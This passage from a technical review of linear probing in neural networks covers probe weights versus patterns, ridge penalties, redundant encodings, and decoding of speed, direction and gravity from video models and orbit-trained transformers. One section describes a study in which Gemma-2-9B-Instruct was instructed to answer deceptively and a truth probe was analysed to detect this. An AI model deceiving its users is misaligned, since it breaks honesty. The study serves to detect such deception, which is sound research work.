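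The pattern can also mislead when variables are correlated. Suppose one unit stores an object's mass and another its size, each with a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8 between them. A probe for mass has the weights (1, 0), which correctly single out the first unit, but its pattern is (1, 0.8), even though the second unit stores size. Haufe and colleagues accept that their method can't separate correlated signals. It also can't correct for a bad probe, because noise left in the probe's output carries over into the pattern.

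### How far apart they are in trained networks

*Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) compared weights and patterns in image networks, using features the researchers could add or remove, such as a timestamp on photographs of skin lesions. It defined the true direction as the change in a layer's activations when an image gained the feature. In every convolutional layer of the network VGG16, on all three datasets, the patterns were closer to this direction than a linear classifier's weights were. The weights were better at separating images with the feature from those without it, because the classifier optimises for that separation. The weights also depended on the penalty and on how the researchers scaled the activations.

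In language models, a probe's weights and its pattern can point in very different directions. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* reports both vectors for 150 probes. The median cosine between them (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle) was only 0.30 on LLaMA 3.1 8B, an angle of about 73 degrees, and 0.23 on Qwen 2.5 7B, about 77 degrees. The pattern was almost identical to the difference between class averages, with a median cosine of 0.99. The weights also changed more between refits. Each probe was fitted five times, and any two fits shared three quarters of their training questions. Between each probe's two least similar fits, the median cosine was 0.82 to 0.84 for the weights and 0.99 for the patterns.

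Different directions can classify equally well. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), probe weights and differences between averages pointed in different directions but sorted a model's failures on medical tasks into three types with 51.2% and 51.5% accuracy. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) fitted probes in three ways to predict the outcome of conflicts between instructions and got three distinct directions, with peak accuracies of 0.81, 0.92 and 0.97. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026), several probes on a maze-solving model were 78% to 85% accurate, but their directions were not reproducible.

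A probe's weights can point in a similar direction to the difference between the class averages. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) reports a mean cosine similarity of 0.85 between the two across 28 layers. They are parallel exactly when the weight vector is a principal direction of the activations, for example when all units are uncorrelated and equally variable. Whether a layer comes close to this condition has to be measured.

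### Why quiet directions get large weights

Emneby and colleagues, whose edits along an unpenalised probe's direction barely changed a model's output, explain the failure with a formula. Along each principal direction of the activations, a regression probe's weight is

weight = c / (v + λ/n)

where c is the covariance with the target in the training data, v is the variance along that direction, n is the number of examples and λ is the ridge penalty. Without a penalty, a small v makes the weight large even if c is only sampling noise.

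Suppose there are 10,000 examples and the target has a variance of 1. One direction has a variance of 4 and a real covariance of 1 with the target. Another has a variance of 0.000001 and no real relation to the target, but in a sample of this size, chance alone typically gives it a covariance of about 0.00001.

| Direction | Weight with λ = 0 | Weight with λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Loud | 0.25 | 0.25 |
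| Quiet | 10 | 0.01 |

Without a penalty, the weight vector points almost entirely along the quiet direction. This has little effect on the predictions, because activations vary so little along that direction that a weight of 10 typically shifts a prediction by 0.01, while the loud direction typically shifts it by 0.5. Editing the activations by an ordinary amount along this weight vector would change almost nothing the network uses.

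Emneby and colleagues tested this on two networks. The first was a small transformer trained on sequences from a process with three hidden states, and the target was the probability of each state given the sequence so far, which they could calculate exactly. The second was Llama-2-7B, with people's birth years as the target. They took the activation for one person's name, replaced its component along the probe's direction with another person's, and checked whether the predicted decade of birth changed to the second person's.

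For comparison, they used distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to learn a direction for which such swaps produce the right output, without optimizing for decoding. They fitted ridge probes with a range of penalties and kept the probe whose interventions worked best. Both errors in the table are mean squared errors.

| Network | Direction | Decoding error | Intervention error | Variance along direction | Angle to DAS |
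|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | No penalty | 0.0001 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 | 89.8° |
| Small transformer | Ridge | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 | 28.9° |
| Small transformer | DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B | No penalty | 0.07 | 13.7 | 0.02 | 84.7° |
| Llama-2-7B | Ridge | 0.25 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26.3° |
| Llama-2-7B | DAS | 0.69 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |

The unpenalised probes decoded best, but their directions were useless for interventions. On Llama-2-7B, their error of 13.7 was the same as with no intervention. The ridge directions worked nearly as well as those from DAS, although causal data was used only to choose their penalty. Even the best directions only halved the error on Llama-2-7B.

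The bad probe could be detected from its held-out error on Llama-2-7B but not on the small transformer. On Llama-2-7B, the unpenalised probe's decoding error rose from 0.05 on its training examples to 0.38 on new ones. On the small transformer, the unpenalised probe had no effect even though its held-out error was 0.0004, less than a tenth of the ridge probe's 0.0049. A researcher who chose the penalty by held-out score, as is usual, would have picked the unpenalised probe for the small transformer.

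Emneby and colleagues therefore recommend fitting probes with a range of penalties and choosing the one whose interventions come closest to the correct output. This requires knowing the correct output. Because the interventions are used to choose the direction, they no longer test it independently, so the chosen direction should be tested on new examples. In their main experiments, they did not hold out examples for this test. Their theory covers only regression probes, and it explains why unpenalised probes fail without proving that penalised ones succeed.

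### The penalty as a dial

As λ grows large, the formula's denominator becomes the same for every direction, and the weights become proportional to the covariance with the target. That is the pattern Haufe and colleagues derived for least squares. Increasing the ridge penalty therefore gradually turns the probe from the best predictor on its training data towards the pattern. On Llama-2-7B, interventions worked best with a probe between the two. The chosen ridge probe largely ignored the leading principal direction, which had 6,700 times more variance than the probe's own, so a large penalty doesn't simply favour whatever varies most.

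Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?*, measured the whole range for yes-or-no labels. Their directions are

w ∝ (S + λI)⁻¹ (μ₁ − μ₀)

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the class averages, S is the covariance within the classes and I is the identity matrix. Ridge regression on the same labels gives the same family of directions. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, they used each direction both to detect truthfulness or sentiment and to steer the model by adding it to the activation. To keep the comparison fair, they adjusted the strength so that every direction disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated sentences equally.

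In all six combinations of model and concept, the best direction for detection was not the best for steering. Detection worked best with λ near the average variance within the classes, where the AUC was 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the plain difference of averages. Steering worked best with λ at 10 to 316 times that variance, which gives a direction much nearer the difference of averages. For truthfulness, the best detector had 21% to 64% of the steering effect of the difference of averages. For sentiment, the two steered about equally well, and directions between them did 27% to 56% better, but this gain shrank or disappeared when the texts for detection and steering matched.

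### More than one copy

A layer may also store the variable more than once. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives the example h = (y, y). The weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½) all predict y perfectly, so a unit with a weight of 0 may still store the variable. If y has a variance of 1, every entry of Σ is 1, and all three weight vectors have the pattern (1, 1), which shows both copies.

If a network stores y twice, as (y, y), removing the direction (1, 0) leaves (0, y), and a new probe can still read y. Jiang found similar redundancy in small networks trained on tasks such as tracking the depth of nested brackets. After he removed one probe direction, a refitted probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original probe's in 58 of 60 runs. In one pretrained model, activations varied no more along the probe's direction than along a random one, and removing the probe's direction lowered task accuracy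 by 0.02%. Removing every direction from which a probe could read the variable eliminated almost all of the model's performance on the same task.

### A truth probe taken apart

A direction can affect a network's output even when its largest components do not. Tiwari and colleagues studied a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct after telling the model to answer deceptively when asked whether statements were true or false. They found the direction by regressing activations on the labels, so it was already a pattern and not a set of decoding weights. Removing it changed 18.1% of the answers.

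They then used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that approximates each activation as a sum of a few of 16,384 fixed directions, called features. They ranked the features once by how closely each aligned with the probe's direction and once by how sensitive the model's answer was to each. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Chance would give about 0.6, so the rankings are related, but weakly.

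Removing features that ranked high for both the probe and the model changed many more answers than removing features that ranked high only for the probe, but the gap shrank on statements not used to rank the features. On those statements, removing the first group changed 12.2% of answers and removing the second changed 8.5%. The next table compares sets of 16 features.

| Features removed | Answers changed | Relative change in the probe's output |
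|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the probe's output | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest sensitivity | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The top row explains much of why alignment fails. A feature's contribution to the probe's output is its alignment multiplied by its strength in the current input, so a well-aligned feature that is rarely active contributes little. Tiwari and colleagues took strength into account to find the top row's features, and removing those features had nearly the same effect as removing the whole direction. The probe contained usable information about what drives the answer, but that information could not be found from the probe's geometry alone. These results come from one layer of one model.

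They had ruled out a logistic regression probe for this analysis because its most important features changed with the penalty. Its training accuracy was 98% to 100% at every penalty they tried, but the top 30 features with no penalty and the top 30 with the strongest penalty had only 7% of their combined members in common.

### What the weights alone can support

Haufe and colleagues note that when an accurate probe gives nonzero weights to two units, one can infer only that at least one of them contains the signal. The size and sign of a single weight do not show which unit does.

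Finding how the activations change with the variable requires their covariance as well as the probe's weights, and the result holds only for the data used to compute that covariance. In the earlier example, the layer stores an object's positions x₁ and x₂ in two successive frames, and the weights (−1, 1) give its velocity per frame. If the clips start at random positions regardless of velocity, x₁ is unrelated to velocity and the pattern is (0, 1). If the midpoint of the motion is random regardless of velocity instead, the pattern is (−½, ½). The network and the probe are the same in both cases. Finding out whether later layers use the velocity still requires an intervention.

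## How are speed, direction and gravity decoded from vision and video models?

A physics simulator records the exact position and velocity of every object, so researchers who probe for physical quantities avoid the disputes over labels that arise when probing for truth. They still have to choose how to express each quantity as numbers, which activations to average and what to compare the score with. These choices can change the result as much as the choice of network does.

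### Joint angles in photographs

Still images are the simplest case. Shkolnikov (2026) calculated how far each finger was bent in 8,000 photographs of hands, then fitted ridge regression probes to the averaged activations of fourteen frozen models. The probe on the image model SigLIP 2 was trained on 6,400 photographs and had an average error of 6.1° on the other 1,600. Shkolnikov also asked Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which takes images and answers in text, to state the angles, and the best prompt gave an error of 20.0°.

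The paper's main ratio of 3.3 between these errors compares two different models. Using a probe on Qwen itself, which had an error of 7.3°, lowers the ratio to 2.7. The probe had also learned from thousands of labelled hands, while the prompt contained three examples. After fine-tuning on 2,000 labelled photographs, Qwen's written answers had an error of 7.5°, so training on labelled examples removed nearly all of the difference.

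Errors in degrees should also be compared with a baseline. The angles have a standard deviation of about 5° for the thumb and 13° to 16° for the other fingers. If their distributions are roughly bell-shaped, always guessing the average would give an error of 9° to 11°, about half the error of the written answers. The best probe's R² was 0.56, and no model's probe exceeded 0.20 for the thumb. Shkolnikov chose the probes' settings on the test photographs, but a stricter cross-validation gave almost the same R².

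### Designing a test for motion

A single frame of a ball in mid-air looks the same whichever way the ball is moving. *Frozen in a Frame* (2026) therefore recommends fitting linear probes for velocity to activations from one frame, then from two consecutive frames, then from a longer window. If the single-frame probe succeeds, the scene contains some other cue that reveals the velocity. In the clips used in *V-JEPA-LM* (2026), the object's position at the first time step determined its direction of motion. SigLIP, which processes each image separately, identified the direction with 97.4% accuracy, compared with 98.8% for the video model V-JEPA. For speed, the scores were 73.5% and 81.2%.

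Varying the starting position independently of the motion prevents this. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) rendered 392 clips of a ball crossing a floor in a straight line, one for each combination of eight directions, seven speeds and seven starting positions. In *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026) simulated 200 videos for each of three scenarios. They gave all balls the same density so that a ball's mass could be inferred from the video, but as a result a probe cannot separate mass from size.

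Kneifl and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation and kept all frames of a video in the same fold. They also refitted every probe after shuffling the labels between videos, which gave an average R² of −0.056. The shuffling test would expose a leak between training and test data, but it would not detect a probe that relies on something correlated with the target.

A simple scene can make a test too easy. In *CALIPER*, Mehta and Baviskar (2026) simulated a puck striking a box of unknown mass and friction. A ridge regression used activations from two complete strikes to predict how far the box would slide after a third. With a fixed camera and an empty table, R² was 0.995 for V-JEPA 2, 0.996 for raw pixels and 0.977 for an untrained vision transformer. Under a fixed camera, each distance corresponds to a fixed pattern of pixels, which almost any network preserves. When the camera, lighting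 and background objects changed from clip to clip, V-JEPA 2 scored 0.974, pixels 0.861 and the untrained network 0.476. Predicting from the speed of the third strike alone gave 0.514.

### Coordinates for velocity

Velocity has two common descriptions. Cartesian coordinates give its horizontal and vertical components, while polar coordinates give the speed r and the direction θ:

vₓ = r cos θ

v_y = r sin θ

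A good score for vₓ can hide ignorance of the speed. In Joseph and colleagues' clips, the speeds run from 1 to 7 metres per second in every direction, so their mean is 4 and the mean of their squares is 20. A layer that stored only the direction would still give an R² for vₓ of

(mean of r)² / (mean of r²) = 16/20 = 0.80

A layer that stored only the speed would give 0. Separate probes for speed and direction avoid this ambiguity.

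Direction needs a further step because 359° and 1° are almost the same direction but very different numbers. Researchers therefore train the probe to predict the angle's sine and cosine, which together locate a point on a circle, and convert the predictions back into an angle. If a layer stores eight evenly spaced directions as exact points on a circle, a linear probe has an R² of 1 for the sine and cosine but only 0.65 for the angle in degrees (0°, 45°, ..., 315°).

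### Which activations to average

A video transformer computes hundreds or thousands of vectors for each clip, and averaging them all mixes the object with its background. Shkolnikov replaced the average with attention pooling on the image model DINOv2, which raised R² for head pose in photographs from 0.53 to 0.89. Mehta and Baviskar joined the activations of successive frames end to end instead of averaging them. This raised R² for friction from 0.36 to 0.67 on the untrained transformer and from 0.39 to 0.63 on VC-1, a trained model for robot vision. The untrained network therefore ranks below VC-1 with averaging but above it with joined frames.

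If the simulator supplies the object's position, researchers can average only the tokens that cover the object. This keeps the background out of the probe's input, but it also uses the object's true path to select the activations. Researchers can test whether this selection helps the probe by averaging tokens along the same path elsewhere in the frame.

### A jump at a third of the depth

Joseph and colleagues studied V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2, two families of video transformers trained to predict hidden parts of videos. V-JEPA 2 predicts representations of those parts, while VideoMAE-v2 predicts their pixels. The researchers probed every layer, mainly with linear probes on activations averaged over all tokens.

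The first experiment used IntPhys, a set of matched videos in which an object either behaves normally or does something impossible, such as vanishing or changing shape. In all three sizes of V-JEPA 2, probe accuracy was near chance (50%) in the early layers and rose to between 85% and 95% about a third of the way through the network. It peaked in the middle layers and fell towards the output. The largest VideoMAE-v2 showed a similar jump, but smaller versions did not show it reliably.

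Joseph and colleagues call this depth the Physics Emergence Zone. Probes that detected shuffled frames improved at the same depth, but probes that counted objects or classified photographs did not, so the jump does not occur for every target. It appears to concern the order of events in time more generally, since shuffled frames involve no particular law of physics.

In the ball clips, speed and the size of the acceleration were decodable from the earliest layers, but direction became reliably decodable only at the jump. Decoding of both Cartesian components of velocity also improved there, which fits the calculation above, in which direction determines most of vₓ.

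Some information about direction was present earlier, but in the large V-JEPA 2 it was spread over many patches and its form depended on the ball's position. Between layers 7 and 8, probes became able to read direction from a single patch, and probes trained on one half of the frame began to work on the other half. The network therefore starts to compute direction before the jump, which marks the depth at which direction becomes available in a similar form across the frame.

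Joseph and colleagues report no probe on raw pixels or an untrained copy of the model. Their clips show one ball filmed by a fixed overhead camera, much like the scene in which Mehta and Baviskar could not distinguish V-JEPA 2 from raw pixels. Training may therefore have little to do with why speed can be decoded from early layers. The abrupt change in how well direction can be decoded is harder to attribute to the input, though probing an untrained copy would show whether it depends on training. In videos with several objects, probes for velocity improved at the same depth, but their R² stayed below 0.4.

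The study also concludes that the networks do not derive acceleration from velocity, because both become decodable at the same stage. But the clips cannot separate the two quantities. Every accelerating ball starts at rest, so its average velocity over a clip of length T is aT/2, where a is the acceleration. All clips last two thirds of a second, so the acceleration is always three times the average velocity. A probe for acceleration could instead be decoding average velocity or distance travelled. With different starting speeds, the ratio would no longer be fixed.

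### Direction and impossible events

Direction of motion and impossible events become decodable at the same depth, which suggests that the network might use direction of motion to recognise impossible events. To test this, Joseph and colleagues applied a version of iterative nullspace projection to each target and treated all the directions it removed as that target's subspace.

The average angle between the subspace for motion direction and the one for impossible events was about 69° to 75° across most layers. Between 7% and 13% of the second subspace lay within the first, roughly the overlap expected from random subspaces of those sizes. For the largest direction subspace, which has 136 of the 1,024 dimensions, the expected overlap is about 13%. Joseph and colleagues conclude that the network does not reuse its representation of direction.

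That conclusion is stronger than the geometry supports. The paper's procedure finds many probes at right angles to one another that all decode direction, so right angles do not show that two probes decode different things. A network could also use direction to detect an impossible reversal but store the result in new units. Whether a clip is possible is not a weighted sum of the ball's sine and cosine, so there is no reason to expect the probe for possibility to align with the motion directions. Removing the motion subspace and checking whether later layers still detect impossible events would test reuse more directly.

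An intervention on attention gives better evidence that the two scores can diverge. At the depth where the jump occurs, Joseph and colleagues stopped tokens from attending to others within a chosen distance in space, time or both. They measured distance in space in patches and distance in time in steps of two frames.

| Attention removed | Direction, R² | Impossible events, accuracy | ImageNet, accuracy |
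|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 78.3% | 33.7% |
| Within 7 patches | 0.93 | 62.2% | 33.5% |
| Within 3 time steps | 0.83 | 51.9% | 30.3% |
| Within 3 patches and 1 time step | 0.14 | 61.7% | 33.1% |

Removing attention to nearby times reduced the detection of impossible events almost to chance, but direction remained easy to decode. The combined suppression nearly eliminated direction decoding but left some ability to detect impossible events. Joseph and colleagues interpret these losses as evidence that both tasks depend on local attention. Accuracy in classifying photographs changed little at these settings, although the widest combined suppression reduced it to 11.2%.

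### Steering a probe's reading

Many units in the feed-forward part of V-JEPA 2's layers respond to direction approximately as

activation = β₀ + β₁ cos θ + β₂ sin θ

The angle of the point (β₁, β₂) is the unit's preferred direction. For instance, a unit with β₁ = β₂ = 1 responds most strongly at 45°. The preferred directions are disorganised at layer 0 but cover the whole circle by layer 8. Joseph and colleagues compare this ring to the way groups of neurons in the visual cortex encode motion. They found no such ring for speed.

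They could nevertheless train about 40 to 50 probes for direction in sequence before the score approached chance. To steer the activations, they changed the components along these probes' directions so that the probes would output a chosen angle. Using one probe had little effect, but using 20 reduced an evaluation probe's average distance from the 90° target from 82.9° to 11.9°.

The evaluation probe was trained on different clips from the probes used for steering, so the edit's effect was not specific to one fitted probe. But Joseph and colleagues measured that effect only with the evaluation probe. They did not test whether the edited activations changed the output of V-JEPA 2's predictor, which forecasts representations of hidden or future patches. They therefore showed that they could change the direction of motion a linear probe decodes, but not that V-JEPA 2 uses this information to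 predict where the ball goes.

The experiment also doesn't show that steering this reading requires dozens of dimensions. Let μ₀ and μ₉₀ be the average activations for balls moving at 0° and 90°, and suppose that a linear probe reads both directions accurately. Adding the single vector μ₉₀ − μ₀ to an activation for 0° changes the probe's sine and cosine outputs by the difference between their averages for the two directions, which moves its reading to 90°.

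Probe weights need more dimensions because they also cancel unrelated variation. In the layer from the previous section, h₁ = z + n and h₂ = n, where z is the target. The probe's weights are (1, −1), and removing that direction leaves (z + 2n)/2 in both units. If z and n are independent and have equal variance, a new probe can still read z with an R² of 0.2. The procedure therefore counts two directions for a variable stored in one unit. Removing the pattern (1, 0) instead removes z completely.

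Removing at most two suitably chosen directions from the activations eliminates every correlation with sine and cosine together in the data used to find those directions. A sequence of 40 or 50 probes shows that many combinations of activations can predict direction, but it does not measure the smallest number of dimensions that an edit needs. Joseph and colleagues also report that editing only the ring of feed-forward units did not steer direction effectively, perhaps because other parts of the layer carried it too.

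### Physical quantities inside video generators

Kneifl and colleagues studied generators instead of encoders. A video diffusion model learns to remove noise from compressed videos, called latents. It generates a new latent by starting from noise and removing it over many steps. They used Wan 2.1, CogVideoX-1.5 and Open-Sora 2.0, which can all continue a video from a given first frame.

The researchers compressed each simulated video, added a known amount of noise and ran the transformer once. They averaged the activations over a disk of tokens centred on the object and fitted ridge probes to the averages. The input baseline used the noisy compressed video and the compressed first frame, averaged in the same way. The table gives R² for the activations when signal and noise were equally strong, with the margin over the input baseline in brackets.

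| Quantity | Wan | CogVideoX | Open-Sora |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling speed | 0.98 (+0.14) | 0.98 (+0.13) | 0.91 (+0.13) |
| Horizontal rolling direction | 0.99 (+0.07) | 0.99 (+0.25) | 0.87 (−0.01) |
| Radius of the rolling ball | 0.99 (+0.68) | 0.97 (+0.56) | 0.95 (+0.37) |
| Gravity | 0.92 (+0.65) | 0.90 (+0.69) | 0.61 (+0.31) |
| Launch angle | 0.95 (+0.69) | 0.92 (+0.58) | 0.83 (+0.65) |
| Angle between colliding balls' paths | 0.54 (+0.59) | 0.33 (+0.31) | 0.03 (−0.02) |

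Gravity varied between simulated throws, so a probe could not succeed by learning a single constant. Even with very little noise, probes on the activations beat the input baseline by at least 0.40 for gravity and launch angle in every model. For rolling speed and direction, the margin shrank as the noise decreased, because the clean latent encoded both linearly.

At the highest noise level, the input baseline was at chance for every quantity, but the rolling ball's motion could already be decoded precisely from the activations. The data processing inequality rules out Kneifl and colleagues' claim that the transformers "add information beyond their input". The first frame contains no motion, so the information about it must have been in the noisy latent, and the transformer made it available to a linear probe.

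The margins also depend on how the researchers average the input. In Wan, the margin for a rolling ball's radius was 0.68 when they averaged within the disk but only 0.04 when they averaged all tokens. The disk grows with the ball, which may remove information about the ball's size from the input baseline. The disk also follows the ball, so averaging within it discards the ball's position in each frame, which could be used to calculate speed and gravity. An input probe that kept those positions would be a stronger baseline.

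Comparing a trained transformer with an untrained one would separate the effect of training from that of the architecture. Jain and Wu (2026) made this comparison in *RigidBench* by probing Wan for an object's position. Averaged over layers and noise levels, a linear probe had an R² of 0.71 on the trained transformer and 0.39 on one with random weights. The gap was smaller with nonlinear probes, which had R² values of 0.88 and 0.77. Training made position easier to decode, but the untrained transformer preserved much of the information about it. These results are not a baseline for gravity, because decoding gravity requires information from several frames.

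### Where the information is

The disk contained only 1% to 2% of the tokens, but motion could usually be decoded better from it than from an average over the whole video. For gravity in Wan, R² was 0.92 with the disk and 0.13 with the average. To check whether the advantage came only from following the ball's path, Kneifl and colleagues moved a second disk of the same size along a mirrored path that did not cover the ball. The second disk retained some information about direction, but much less than the first. When they fixed the second disk in place, the scores dropped sharply.

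Tokens on the object also combined information from different times. Speed and gravity could not be decoded from a single video frame. For gravity, probes reached an R² of 0.07 to 0.12 on one frame of the clean latent, which compresses several video frames, and 0.41 to 0.81 on the transformer's activations for one latent frame. Every token can attend to the whole clip, including later frames, so the activations at one time can contain information about motion at other times.

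In the collision videos, Wan's activations from before the collision held 80% as much information about the speed afterwards as its activations from the later frames. The figure was 57% for CogVideoX and 51% for Open-Sora. The speeds before and after the collision were almost uncorrelated. Kneifl and colleagues call the result anticipation, but the transformer had access to a noisy version of the later frames, so it did not have to predict them from the earlier ones alone.

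Linear probes on Open-Sora failed to recover the angle between two balls' paths before they collided. One possible explanation is that the angle depends on both balls' directions, and either one alone gives almost no information about it. A linear probe can therefore succeed only if the transformer has already combined them. In Wan, probes read each ball's direction with an R² of 0.95 but the angle between the paths with only 0.54. Probes on Open-Sora also read each ball's horizontal direction poorly, with a score of only 0.42.

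### New scenes and changed motion

Kneifl and colleagues next trained probes on one scene and tested them on another. They changed the floor, replaced the rolling ball with a can, moved the camera or increased the number of colliding balls from two to five. Without adjustment, 26 of 57 R² scores were negative and the median was 0.16. The predictions still had a median correlation of 0.90 with the truth, so most errors came from the wrong scale or offset.

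Adjusting only the scale and offset with ten labelled videos from the new scene gave a median R² of 0.88 for Wan, 0.91 for CogVideoX and 0.30 for Open-Sora. Transfer was worst when the camera changed. Probes that averaged all tokens transferred well only when a can replaced the ball, which left the background and number of objects unchanged. The good transfer in Wan and CogVideoX is evidence that the probes do not depend entirely on one scene's appearance, but they still need recalibration to measure speed accurately in a new scene.

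To test steering, Kneifl and colleagues selected 52 random starting points from which each model normally made a ball roll left. During the first quarter of generation, they moved one layer's activations towards the probe's direction for rightward motion. A separate image-recognition model tracked the ball in the resulting video.

| Result | Wan | CogVideoX | Open-Sora |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed to right after steering | 45% | 35% | 31% |
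| Changed to right after a text instruction | 30% | 1.7% | 4% |
| Changed to right after the opposite edit | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Still clearly rolling left after the opposite edit | 77% | 50% | 33% |

This is stronger evidence that the edits affect output than a change in a probe's reading would be. The last row also shows that the edits often disrupted the motion. In Open-Sora, the tracker could identify leftward motion in only a third of the videos after the opposite edit, which should have left a left-rolling ball on course. The experiment did not include a random edit of the same size, which would show how often disruption alone makes a ball roll right.

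The successful edits used a separate vector for every token, 32,760 of them in Wan. When these were averaged into one vector, weak edits had no effect and strong ones damaged the video without steering the ball. Kneifl and colleagues could not get an edit to work for gravity or speed. The accurate gravity probe is therefore evidence only that gravity can be decoded. The evidence for an effect on generation is limited to a left–right choice in one rolling scene.

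### Plausibility in videos that a model did not generate

Other studies have found that video generators often produce videos that violate physical laws. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) asked whether the generators nonetheless distinguish possible from impossible events. They ran each generator's sampling process backwards on existing clips, from clean video to noise, and trained linear probes on the activations along the way.

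Accuracy averaged 81.3% across two sets of clips for a 1.3-billion-parameter version of Wan, compared with 71.4% for the large V-JEPA 2. Linear probes on the compressed videos before they entered the transformers scored 50%. On IntPhys 2, which has more realistic scenes and moving cameras, all the generators and encoders scored between about 55% and 68%.

The comparison with V-JEPA 2 averages results over layers. Joseph and colleagues found that probes on the model's first third of layers perform near chance and probes on its middle layers do much better, so averaging can lower its score even if the middle layers encode the information well. Kneifl and colleagues report that *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (Punzo, Caselli and colleagues, 2026) found V-JEPA best in a different comparison, so the ranking is not settled.

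A probe's success on existing clips also does not show that a generator had the correct physics available when it made a faulty video. Esmati and colleagues cite other work for the physical errors in generated videos and do not measure those errors alongside the activations. The network may be able to separate possible from impossible motion in complete clips, yet fail to generate a possible video from noise.

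The researchers intervened during generation by adding noise to one transformer block at a time. Probes decoded plausibility best at block 22 of Wan's 30, but disrupting blocks 3 to 5 had the largest effect. They measured this effect by converting the generated videos back into activations and applying their plausibility probes. The experiment shows that early disruption changes the videos in a way those probes detect, but the noise could have damaged the picture in ways that a probe misclassifies as impossible physics.

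*Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (Ghorbani, 2026) questions the claim that plausibility is absent from the transformer's input. Ghorbani calculated the size of the change in Wan's clean latent between neighbouring frames, for each part of the picture. A linear probe on these sizes chose the possible video from a matched pair 78% of the time. The earlier 50% score came from judging clips separately, so the two percentages are not directly comparable, but the latent contained usable information about plausibility. A linear probe had failed to find it because calculating the size of a change is a nonlinear step.

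Ghorbani also tested a fairer output baseline in models that generate human movement as joint positions. These models estimate the finished motion at every step, and Ghorbani used conditional probing to measure what the activations add to that estimate. For balance and flight, adding activations improved prediction by at most 0.01 once Ghorbani tuned both readouts equally. The exception was the rate at which a jumping body falls, where activations added about 0.08 to R² early in generation in one of the two model types, but this gain faded as the estimate improved. The results come from motion models, not video models, but they show how a poor readout of the output can make a model appear to have hidden physical knowledge.

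### Can probes rule out a physics engine?

Joseph and colleagues use the term physics engine for a compact set of variables, such as position and velocity, that a network updates and reuses across tasks. They argue that V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2 instead spread physical information over many dimensions and represent it separately for each task.

The models' use of polar rather than Cartesian coordinates does not rule out a compact state, because an engine could store speed and direction instead of two velocity components. The number of successful probes does not rule one out either. A network could make many copies of two numbers and mix them with other variables, so probes could find dozens of useful directions even though the underlying state is small. Linear probes can also miss a state stored in coordinates that the researcher did not try, as happened with the Othello model.

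The studies differ on how concentrated the information is at the object's location. Joseph and colleagues could decode direction from across the frame in V-JEPA 2 after the jump. In video generators, Kneifl and colleagues found much more information in tokens on the object than in other tokens. The networks and training methods differ, so neither result establishes a general rule about video models, though the concentrated information in generators resembles the separate record for each object that an engine might use.

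One way to test whether V-JEPA 2 reuses its representation of direction would be to change a ball's direction in the activations and run the predictor. If the network uses a shared physical state, the forecast should move the ball along the new path, and later judgements about impossible motion should change accordingly. Without such a test, the evidence shows only that Joseph and colleagues did not find a small linear subspace shared by their motion and plausibility probes, which does not establish that the network lacks a physics engine.

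## If force or energy can be decoded, has the network learned the physical law?

Newton's law of gravitation gives the force between a planet and its star as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the star, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Johannes Kepler had earlier described the orbits themselves: each planet follows an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. Kepler's ellipses predict where a planet will be, but Newton's law also applies to tides and falling objects. In 2025 and 2026, three groups studied transformers trained on simulated orbits to find out whether the networks had gone from Kepler to Newton. They reached different conclusions, largely because they measured different things.

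### Accurate orbits, wrong forces

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, simulated 10 million solar systems with one star and up to ten planets each. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins to turn each orbit into a sequence of tokens, then trained a 109-million-parameter transformer to predict the next token. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999. Even 100 steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming the planet had not moved.

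They then fine-tuned the network to predict forces. In one test, they trained it on 1% of the force vectors along the orbits of the Solar System's planets, and it predicted the rest badly. In a larger test, they trained it on the size of the force in about 9,000 systems with one planet each, and it predicted the size of the force in 1,000 others.

To see what law the predictions followed, Vafa and colleagues used symbolic regression, a computer search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. The search gave a different formula for each of five samples of the predictions, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) and F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). They also built an "oracle" that received the true masses, positions and velocities and averaged the known forces of the two most similar cases. The same search on the oracle's predictions found Newton's law all five times. They concluded that the network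 had learned piecemeal heuristics instead of one law.

The oracle had an advantage, though, because it received the planet's mass, m₁, directly. A light planet's acceleration does not depend on its own mass, so its path reveals almost nothing about m₁, and nobody could calculate the force from the coordinates alone. The network could have learned the missing constant only from the training data, which included two labelled moments from each test system. A further experiment weakens this objection. The researchers trained another transformer on pairs of bodies with more similar masses, where both masses affect the motion, and the resulting formula, F ∝ m₁/exp(r), was still wrong.

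### The inductive bias probe

A handful of examples never determines how a learner should treat new cases. The learner's inductive bias is its tendency to extrapolate in one way rather than another. Vafa and colleagues define a world model as a set of states and a rule that assigns each input to a state, and they argue that a network with the right world model should extrapolate according to those states. In Othello, the state is the board position, and different orders of moves can lead to the same position. Their inductive bias probe tests whether a network extrapolates according to the states.

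1. Give each state a random label, 0 or 1.
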